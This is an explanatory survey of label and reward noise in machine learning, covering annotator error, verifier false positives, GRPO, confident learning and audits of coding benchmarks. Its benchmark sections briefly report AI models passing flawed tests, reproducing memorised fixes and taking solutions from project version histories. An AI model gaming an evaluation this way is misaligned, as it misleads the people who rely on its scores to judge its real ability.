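# Learning from noisy labels and noisy value signals, and what noise does to training over long horizons

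## Labels, rewards and value estimates, and how each can be wrong

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label, the answer the model should give, and training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did, but isn't given the right answer. Both methods treat the label or reward as correct, although it is often wrong. Researchers who study noisy labels and rewards measure how often they are wrong and in what way, work out how the errors affect the trained model, and look for training methods that limit the damage.

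A noisy label is a training label that differs from the correct one, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. The noise rate of a dataset is the share of its labels that are wrong. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) traces these errors to several causes. The picture may contain too little information to determine the correct label. Experts make mistakes, and they also disagree when the task is partly a matter of judgement, as when two cardiologists mark the boundaries of a heartbeat at slightly different points on the same recording. Some errors are clerical, and estimates put encoding errors at around 5% in real databases. Total noise rates can be much higher, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for reported rates in real datasets.

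The second kind of signal is a reward for a finished task. Suppose a language model solves an algebra problem and a program compares its answer with an answer key. The program is called a verifier, and training against it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a verifier that compares strings of characters may give a correct answer no reward, which is a false negative. A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, for instance when the model writes a faulty program that passes all the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found both kinds of error across 58 studies of automatic rewards.

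A value estimate is harder to picture because nobody observes the quantity it estimates. For example, suppose an agent is partway through repairing a piece of software. A second network predicts that the repair will succeed with probability 0.7, and training uses this 0.7 as the target for the prediction one step earlier. If the true probability is 0.4, the training process itself introduces an error by moving the earlier prediction towards a wrong number, even though no annotator or verifier has made a mistake.

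Statisticians had worked on misclassified samples since the 1960s, but learning theory took up the problem with Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. In their model, a source draws each example correctly and then reverses its yes-or-no label with a fixed probability, independently of everything else. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credited them with the first treatment in that literature and noted that experimenters had widely adopted the model. The problem became more pressing with deep neural networks, because a large network can fit almost any set of labels, right or wrong. Song and colleagues reviewed 57 methods for training such networks on noisy data. The problem then arose in language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, divides that history into three overlapping phases: training on a learned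 model of human preferences from 2022, training on verifiable answers from 2023, and training agents that act over many turns from 2024. The survey by Gupta and Joshi covers the most recent work, in which the "label" is a program's verdict.

### Kinds of noise

The simplest noise is completely random, so every label has the same chance of being wrong. Class-conditional noise depends only on the true class. Instance-dependent noise depends on the particular example, so a blurred photograph or a hard question is more likely to be mislabeled. Frénay and Kabán call these three types noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", terms borrowed from the statistics of missing data. They give errors near the boundary between two classes as the typical case of noise "not at random".

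A transition matrix describes the first two kinds completely. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ receives the label $j$. With symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ and $c$ classes, a label stays correct with probability $1-\tau$ and moves to each of the other classes with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. Real confusions are seldom so even. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people are more likely to confuse with a cat than with a fish. An invented matrix for these three classes might look like this:

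| True class | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat | Recorded as fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If the three classes are equally common, the overall noise rate is 14%, but this figure doesn't show that nearly all of the errors are mix-ups between dogs and cats. A single matrix can't describe instance-dependent noise, because the probabilities $\rho_{ij}(x)$ depend on the example. Estimating a separate matrix for every possible photograph is far harder than estimating one, and Song and colleagues report that most existing methods assume a single matrix for this reason.

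The most important distinction for training is between random and systematic error. Gupta and Joshi count a reward error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A verifier that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones can therefore still err at random. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. More data averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

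Angluin and Laird's analysis makes clear how much random error a learner can survive. Take a rule that is wrong on a fraction $d$ of examples, and let an independent coin reverse each recorded label with probability $\eta$. The rule disagrees with the record in two situations: it is wrong and the label is right, or it is right and the label is wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\,\eta \;=\; \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

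As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the correct rule ($d = 0$) has the lowest expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels, so a learner that picks the most consistent rule will find it, given enough examples. Noise shrinks the gap in disagreement rate between the correct rule and a rule with error $d$ from $d$ to $d(1-2\eta)$. At a noise rate of 40%, only a fifth of the gap remains. Telling apart two rates that differ by $s$ takes on the order of $1/s^2$ examples, so a gap one fifth as wide requires roughly 25 times as many. At $\eta = 1/2$, the labels carry no information.

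Angluin and Laird contrast random label errors with a "malicious" model, due to Leslie Valiant, in which an adversary picks a fraction of the examples and labels them as harmfully as possible. They report a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a wide class of problems, no algorithm can reach a target error of $\varepsilon$ if the adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more of the data. A learner that aims at 95% accuracy can thus tolerate nearly 50% random errors but fewer than 5% malicious ones. Few real annotators are malicious, and most systematic errors fall between the two models, but the comparison shows that a noise rate alone is little help in predicting the harm.

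### Noisy targets under squared loss

The clearest way to see why random errors average out is to look at squared loss, the usual measure of error when a model predicts a number. Let the recorded target be $\tilde y = y + e$, the true value plus an error. For a given input $x$, the expected loss of a prediction $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tilde y)^2 \mid x\big] \;=\; \big(f-\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid x).$$

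The variance does not depend on $f$, so no prediction can reduce it. The first part is zero when $f$ equals the average target. If the error averages zero at every input, the average target is the true value (or its average, where the true value varies), and the best prediction is the same as with perfect targets. If the error averages $b(x)$, the best prediction is too high by $b(x)$.

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an unreliable room thermometer. If its readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.2 degrees, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. If the thermometer also reads 1 degree high because it is beside a radiator, the average of 10,000 readings will still be about 1 degree too high, because averaging reduces only the scatter.

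The same holds for a neural network with millions of parameters, at least when data are plentiful. Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network to remove grain from photographs, once with clean photographs as targets and once with grainy ones. With Gaussian noise, the network trained on clean targets scored 31.63 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, and the one trained only on grainy targets scored 31.61, a difference within the range of chance. With Poisson noise, the grain of low-light photography, the scores were 30.59 and 30.57. Poisson noise varies with the brightness of the picture, so it is a kind of instance-dependent noise, but it does no lasting harm because its mean is still zero at every brightness. An error that depends on the example is therefore systematic in the damaging sense only if its average also differs from zero.

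With finite data, zero-mean noise adds error equal to the variance of the noise divided by the number of training examples. Accepting this error can be worthwhile if it allows more examples. In another experiment, Lehtinen and colleagues fixed the total number of exposures and compared two datasets. One had 100 scenes, each with a noisy version and a clean version made by averaging many exposures, and the other had 1,000 scenes with two noisy exposures each. The network trained on the larger, noisier dataset performed better by several tenths of a decibel.

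When random strings of text covered the pictures, squared loss pulled every pixel towards the average colour of the text, a medium gray. Overexposure has a similar effect because clipping the brightest values shifts the mean. For the text, switching to absolute error helped, because its optimum is the median, which is correct as long as text covers the pixel less than half the time. Choosing that loss required knowing what form the corruption took. Without such knowledge, the shift stays in the prediction. *Self-supervised Dynamic CT Perfusion Image Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states the general result for medical scans that if the noise in the target has mean $g(x)$, training converges to the true image plus $g(x)$. If the input and the target share errors, the network also learns to reproduce part of the noise.

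The error in a yes-or-no label cannot have zero mean, because a true 1 can only change to 0 and a true 0 can only change to 1. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being flipped, the average label is 0.8 for true positives and 0.2 for true negatives, and a model trained with squared loss will predict these averages. Its predictions are biased, but a threshold of 0.5 still classifies every example correctly. That threshold can fail when the two error rates differ. For example, if a verifier rejects 60% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, both below 0.5. Right answers still score higher on average, and anyone who knows the two rates can correct for the bias. A verifier that accepts every answer starting with a certain phrase causes a worse problem, because wrong answers with that phrase earn an average reward of 1, more than many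 right answers do, and a correction that uses only the two overall error rates cannot restore the right order.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Rewards and value estimates are used in tasks that unfold in steps. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. The horizon is the number of decisions from the start of a task to its end. When a language model answers a single question, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. For an agent that browses the web or edits code, treating a whole turn as one action is often more natural.

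The return from step $t$ is the total reward the agent collects from there on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the discount with an agent that earns a reward of 1 at its goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the goal sooner. The discount also determines how far ahead the agent looks, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps here. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only the next reward.

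The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state. If a software agent succeeds 40% of the time from some point, and 55% of the time when it runs the tests first, running the tests has an advantage of 0.15.

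Nobody knows these values, so the agent has to estimate them, and the network that does so during training is the critic. There are two basic sources of targets for it. A Monte Carlo target is the return the agent actually went on to collect. It is right on average for the policy that produced it, so the squared-loss argument applies, but it scatters widely because it is the sum of everything that happened afterwards. The alternative is bootstrapping. Here the critic waits for one reward only and fills in the rest with its own next estimate, so that the target for $V(s_t)$ is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The gap between the estimate and this target,

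$$e_t = V(s_t) - \big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\big],$$

is the Bellman residual, and training tries to shrink it. (Textbooks often take the opposite sign, and for a single observed step they speak of the temporal-difference error.) A bootstrapped target scatters much less than a full return. However, if the critic has $V(s_{t+1})$ too high, the target is too high each time the agent passes through that state, and collecting more visits does not help until the later estimate improves. Bootstrapping thus exchanges random error for systematic error. Intermediate schemes add up several real rewards before they turn to an estimate.

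The policy needs a training rule of its own. Policy-gradient methods adjust its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. In a common form, with the discount left aside, this direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. In words, make each action more likely in proportion to its advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. An algorithm has to estimate the expectation from a limited number of attempts, and the estimate can have a very high variance, which slows learning down. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the expected gradient divided by the standard deviation of the estimate. Actor-critic methods raise this ratio by using a critic to supply the advantages. The policy then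 depends on the critic, and errors in the value estimates become errors in the direction of training.

### GRPO

For language models a critic is expensive. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard actor-critic method for them, trains a value network of about the same size as the policy, and since usually only the last token receives a reward, accurate estimates at every earlier token are difficult to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with the value network. Its method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

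$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group average replaces the learned value, and every token in the answer receives the same $A_i$. If all the rewards in a group are identical, their standard deviation is zero, so practitioners usually add a tiny constant to the denominator. Such a group contributes nothing to the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier methods because its learning signal comes entirely from comparing answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

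When advantages are computed from the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards, one wrong reward can change the advantage of every answer in the group. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly rejects one of the right answers, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33. The rejected answer's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so training now discourages it. The other right answer's advantage rises to +2.65, and those of the six wrong answers rise from −0.58 to −0.38.

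The formula also has biases that a perfect verifier would not remove. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers receive the same reward, and a later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis finding that the group comparison underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones.

### Two ways in which a long horizon makes noise worse

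With bootstrapping, the value estimate for one step is the target for the step before, so an error near the end of a task can spread back to the beginning. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava et al., 2026) shows that along a fixed chain of steps, the error in a value estimate equals the sum of all later Bellman residuals. Random residuals partly cancel, but residuals of the same sign accumulate, so a critic can have a small training loss at every step and still be badly wrong about the value of the first.

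GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this problem, but it has the other one because it applies a single reward at the end to every decision along the way. The problem is worse for longer responses. Zhang puts a typical response in the early work on human preferences at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averages some 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics competition, and in one reported set-up for software repair, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, GRPO applies the same penalty to that call and to the dozens of sensible actions after it. Even a perfectly accurate reward is therefore a noisy signal about any one action, and when the verifier misjudges the result, training pushes all 131,000 tokens in the wrong direction.

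## Measuring the noise in training and test labels

Measuring label noise requires comparing labels with another source, because a single label doesn't show whether it is correct. Usually, several people first label the same examples independently, and their rate of agreement is used to estimate the noise rate. Comparing the labels with verified answers or a model's predictions gives an estimate of the transition matrix and identifies the examples most likely to be mislabeled. Someone then re-checks a sample by hand, because every earlier step relies on assumptions about how annotators err.

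### Estimating the noise rate from agreement

Suppose two annotators answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 examples, and each is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is

$$a = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \eta = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators label binary examples independently and each errs at rate $\eta$, they agree with probability $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2$. If they agree 82% of the time, $\eta$ is 0.10. (The equation has a second solution, 0.90, for annotators who are usually wrong.) With 1,000 examples, the estimate of $\eta$ has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. A majority vote of three such annotators is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability $3\eta^2(1-\eta)+\eta^3 = 0.028$, so three labels per example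 would cut the noise rate from 10% to 2.8%. With $c$ classes and symmetric errors, the probability that two annotators agree becomes $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2/(c-1)$, because two annotators who are both wrong may choose different labels.

All of this assumes that annotators err independently. Suppose that 10% of the examples mislead everyone, as a photograph of a wolf-like dog might, and that the annotators err independently on 11.3% of the rest. They again agree 82% of the time, so the formula again gives a noise rate of 10%. The true rate is 20%, and a majority of three is wrong on 13% of the examples. Adding annotators can reduce the majority's error rate to 10% but no further. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them. Whenever some examples are harder than others, the formula underestimates the noise rate.

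### Human errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

Checking these assumptions requires a dataset with both human labels and trusted ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built two in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They started from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer and frog, and treated its official labels as correct. They posted the 50,000 training images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where three workers labeled each image. Each task had ten images and paid $0.03, with a bonus for workers who did more tasks than average. The researchers blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use the official labels to accept or reject work.

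CIFAR-10N has five sets of labels. For CIFAR-100N, its counterpart with 100 classes, one worker labeled each image by choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. Workers could refer to an example picture of every class.

| Label set | How it is made | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third label submitted | 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% |
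| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | Majority vote, with a random choice if all three differ | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N coarse | One worker's choice of group | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-100N fine | One worker's choice of class | 40.20% |

The Worst set is a deliberate stress test, so its 40% is not a typical rate of human error, but it can be used to check whether the three workers erred independently. If they had, all three would have been right on 55.8% of the images, but they were all right on 59.79%. So they tended to make mistakes on the same images, although some of this overlap could come from some classes being harder than others. All three gave the same wrong label on about 240 images, and a majority vote does not correct those errors.

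Workers also favored some labels over others, preferring "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". In CIFAR-100N, they used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times, although each class has 500 images. They confused most classes with fewer than four others, and swapped about 20% of the labels for snakes and worms. CIFAR-100N's 40% noise rate also includes some labels that are not really mistakes. For example, when a picture showed a man holding a flatfish, many workers chose "man", but the official label is "flatfish".

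To test whether the errors depended on the particular image as well as its class, Wei and colleagues made a synthetic version of the noise. They computed the transition matrix of the human labels and flipped the official labels at random with those probabilities, so the synthetic errors depended only on the class. They then sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures. Within a class, the error probabilities varied clearly between clusters in the human version but hardly at all in the synthetic one. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of noise were the same ($p \approx 10^{-36}$).

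With 50,000 images, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value, so the effect on training is a better guide to how large the difference is. A standard network trained on the Random 1 labels classified 85.02% of the test images correctly, and the same network trained on matching synthetic noise did 6.01 percentage points better. The gap was 4.35 points for the Aggregate labels and 9.00 for the Worst labels, but only 1.20 on CIFAR-100N. Some training methods designed for noisy labels showed almost no gap, and one did slightly better on human errors. Experiments with synthetic noise therefore understate the harm from human label errors, at least for standard training on CIFAR-10.

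The memorization experiments suggest a reason. Wei and colleagues counted a training image as memorized when the network gave some class a probability above 95%, and they tracked correctly labeled and mislabeled images separately. Earlier work with synthetic noise had found that networks fit the correctly labeled images first and the mislabeled ones later. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorized mislabeled images more easily under human noise than under synthetic noise. They attribute this to people making mistakes mostly on ambiguous or misleading images. A blurry truck labeled "automobile" resembles real automobiles, so the network can easily fit the wrong label. If a random flip labeled the same truck "frog", the network could fit that label only by memorizing that one picture.

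### Estimating the transition matrix

Given some verified labels, we can estimate the matrix by counting. If an expert checks 100 photographs of dogs and finds the label "cat" on 18 of them, the estimated probability that a dog is labeled a cat is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.04. Estimating rare confusions takes far more data. A matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 entries off the diagonal, and most of them would rest on no observed errors. Accuracy matters because some training methods build the estimated matrix into the loss.

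When there are no verified labels, noise can be estimated from repeated annotations of the same examples. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic et al., 2024) describes a family of methods that do this with expectation-maximization. The algorithm can start by treating the majority vote as the true label and counting how often each annotator gives each label to each class. It then uses those counts to re-estimate the true labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The result is a separate confusion matrix for each annotator. These methods typically assume that annotators work independently, so examples that mislead everyone remain a problem.

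Estimating a matrix for each annotator also requires many labels from each person. In CIFAR-10N, 747 workers gave about 200 labels each, or roughly 20 for each class. The dopanim dataset has only 20 annotators, all student assistants, who gave about 2,600 labels each on 10,484 photographs. The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify wildlife, and show 15 kinds of animals in four groups of lookalikes. The trusted labels are identifications that several iNaturalist users had confirmed. Some annotators received extra training on particular groups, so their skills differ by design.

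The dataset also records information that earlier ones mostly lacked. Annotators set a slider for each class to show how likely they thought it was, which distinguishes doubtful answers from confident ones. Herde and colleagues also recorded how long each answer took and asked annotators about their knowledge of and interest in wildlife. Researchers can use these records to study whether doubt, haste or inexperience predicts errors.

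The dopanim labels are right 67.3% of the time, and accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points. A majority vote over all the labels, about five per image, is right 80.7% of the time. With only two labels per image, a majority vote is right 67.1% of the time, no better than a single label, because the vote is tied whenever the two annotators disagree. A second label is useful for measuring noise, but a majority vote needs at least three labels per image to reduce it.

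A noise rate depends on how the labels were collected as well as on the images. Herde and colleagues list three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, with accuracies of 82.3%, 84.4% and 94.9%. The last set covers a different part of CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10N but has the same ten classes.

### Confident learning

Most datasets have only one label per example, so confident learning uses a classifier as the second annotator. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assume that the noise is class-conditional and estimate how many examples of each true class carry each label. They train the classifier on the noisy labels. To keep an example's own label from affecting its prediction, they divide the data into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. Otherwise, a network could memorize a wrong label and then predict it, which would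 make the label look correct.

The next step sets a threshold for each class. If $X_j$ is the set of examples with recorded label $j$, and $\hat p(j;x)$ is the predicted probability that example $x$ has that label, the threshold is the average over the set:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x).$$

An example with label $i$ counts as a likely member of class $j$ if its predicted probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it meets several thresholds, it counts only toward the class with the highest probability. If it meets none, it is not counted. For example, if the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", a picture labeled "fox" with a predicted probability of 0.85 for "dog" counts as a dog. At 0.70 it would count as neither, even though "dog" is still the most probable class. Separate thresholds keep a classifier that is overconfident about dogs from counting too many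 pictures as mislabeled dogs.

The table of these counts is the confident joint. In an invented dataset of 4,000 pictures it might look like this, with the last two columns scaling each row up to its full number of pictures:

| Recorded label | Counted as fox | Counted as dog | Not counted | Estimated foxes | Estimated dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (1,000 pictures) | 600 | 150 | 250 | 800 | 200 |
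| Dog (3,000 pictures) | 40 | 1,960 | 1,000 | 60 | 2,940 |

The estimated noise rate is 260 out of 4,000, or 6.5%. Of the 860 estimated foxes, 60 are labeled "dog", so the fox-to-dog entry in the transition matrix is 7.0%. The dog-to-fox entry is 200 out of 3,140, or 6.4%. Foxes and dogs are almost equally likely to be mislabeled, but the label "fox" is wrong 20% of the time and the label "dog" only 2%, because dogs are far more common.

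By default, pruning removes the 190 pictures that count towards a class other than their label. Another version uses the estimated totals and removes 200 pictures labelled "fox", starting with those to which the classifier gives the lowest probability of being a fox. A third ranks the pictures by how far the probability of "dog" exceeds that of "fox", and a stricter version removes only the pictures that both rankings select. The final classifier trains on the remaining pictures, with extra weight on the classes that lost the most examples.

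Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 after switching labels at random according to a transition matrix. With 20% of the labels wrong, the method found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. Pruning those examples before training raised the network's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% of the labels wrong, pruning raised accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%, but with 70% wrong, only from 27.0% to 32.4%. This test favours the method, because the synthetic errors were class-conditional, as the method assumes, and the human errors in CIFAR-10N were not. On the real training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, pruning improved accuracy only moderately. Still, *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes confident learning as the state of the art among methods that look for individual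 label errors.

### When hard examples look like errors

Confident learning flags a hard but correctly labeled example as an error when the classifier is confidently wrong about it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, collected examples of this. One picture showed only a small part of an old sewing machine, and another showed an airplane from the pilot's seat, with a runway ahead. In an earlier experiment on product reviews, a simple text classifier often misclassified sarcasm as praise.

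Such mistakes are most common where the labels are good. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten well-known test sets and had five Mechanical Turk workers check each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the original label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors. The share was 82 out of 93 for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages, but only 15 out of 100 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Deleting every flagged digit without a check would remove 85 correctly labeled digits for every 15 mislabeled ones, and those 85 would be the unusual examples that are most useful for training a network.

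The method can also miss errors. If annotators label nearly every husky as a wolf, a classifier trained on those labels will confidently predict "wolf" for a husky, and the method won't flag the wrong labels.

A hand check should therefore include examples that the method did not flag. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this for ImageNet. They and a fourth reviewer examined 1,934 images without knowing which ones the method had flagged, and found a problem with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the others. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, they raised their estimate of the error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%. Much of the increase depends on what counts as an error. Among the unflagged images, the reviewers accepted both the original label and another one for 9.1%, and rejected the original in favour of the alternative they were offered for only 3.2%.

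### Errors in test sets

Wrong test labels distort the measurement of a model even if its training data were perfect. Across the ten test sets, Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. When they compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, removing the label errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged, since all the models had the same test set and most of its labels were right.

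On the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking of the 34 networks. NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. NASNet-large matched the original wrong label on 19.61% of these images and ResNet-18 on only 6.51%. Large networks may have learned the habits of ImageNet's annotators, or researchers may have tuned them to score well on this test. The audit's results fit both explanations. Another network, ResNet-50, suggested the corrected labels, which may have favoured networks that resemble it.

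The reversal could matter in practice where label errors are more common. Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labeled images from the test set to raise the share of mislabeled ones. ResNet-50 beat ResNet-18 on corrected labels at the original share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 overtook it at about 9%. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so someone using those labels to choose between the two would pick the worse network.

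### Errors in coding benchmarks

Newer benchmarks often grade answers with a program instead of a label. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, a model receives a bug report from a real software project and has to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. Before OpenAI published the set in 2024, it had three software engineers review each candidate task and discarded the flawed ones. Scores later stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task.

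They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the bug report did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One bug report described a single problem, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

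The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole set. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the fixes would have struggled to score above about 84%. The audit could also miss tests that consistently accept wrong solutions, because it covered only tasks that o3 failed at least sometimes.

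The errors favor models that saw the original fix during training, because those models can reproduce from memory the exact function name that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests needed but the bug report did not require, and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes.

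OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks, which it then audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups reviewed the flagged tasks separately. A team of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two groups differed most on tests that checked too little and could let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so both totals of broken tasks may be too low.

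An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Loose tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' version histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

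## What noisy labels do to a trained network

The same noise rate can be harmless in one dataset and serious in another, depending on whether the errors change which classifier fits the labels best. If they do, more data will not help. Otherwise, the network needs more examples, and the noise rate determines how many more. Large networks can also memorize wrong labels, so the effect of noise also depends on how long the network trains.

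### When the best classifier survives the noise

The most accurate possible classifier picks the most probable class for each input. A classifier trained on noisy labels learns to pick the most probable recorded label instead. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the two goals are the same if and only if the noise leaves the most probable class unchanged for every input.

Symmetric noise meets this condition even at high rates. With ten classes and 60% noise, annotators give the true label 40% of the time and each wrong label 6.7% of the time. With $c$ classes and noise rate $\tau$, the true label remains the most common as long as $1-\tau > \tau/(c-1)$, or $\tau < (c-1)/c$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) derives the same limit for a learner with unlimited data.

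One-sided errors can do lasting damage at much lower rates. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common animals, and annotators label 60% of the deer as horses but make no other mistakes. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the classifier that fits the labels best calls every deer a horse, so it is wrong on 10% of all images.

On ambiguous images, one-sided labeling errors can change the best guess even when most labels are correct. Say a blurry picture shows a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4. If annotators record 30% of dogs as cats and never make the opposite mistake, the label "dog" has a probability of only 0.42, so the best guess becomes "cat". The training labels alone usually don't reveal this change. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that in most problems, noisy labels are compatible with more than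 one best classifier unless the noise rates are known from elsewhere.

### The data cost of random flips

When label noise doesn't change which classifier is best, extra data can make up for it. Angluin and Laird's analysis implies that flipping each label with probability $\eta$ multiplies the signal by $1-2\eta$, so the number of examples has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$.

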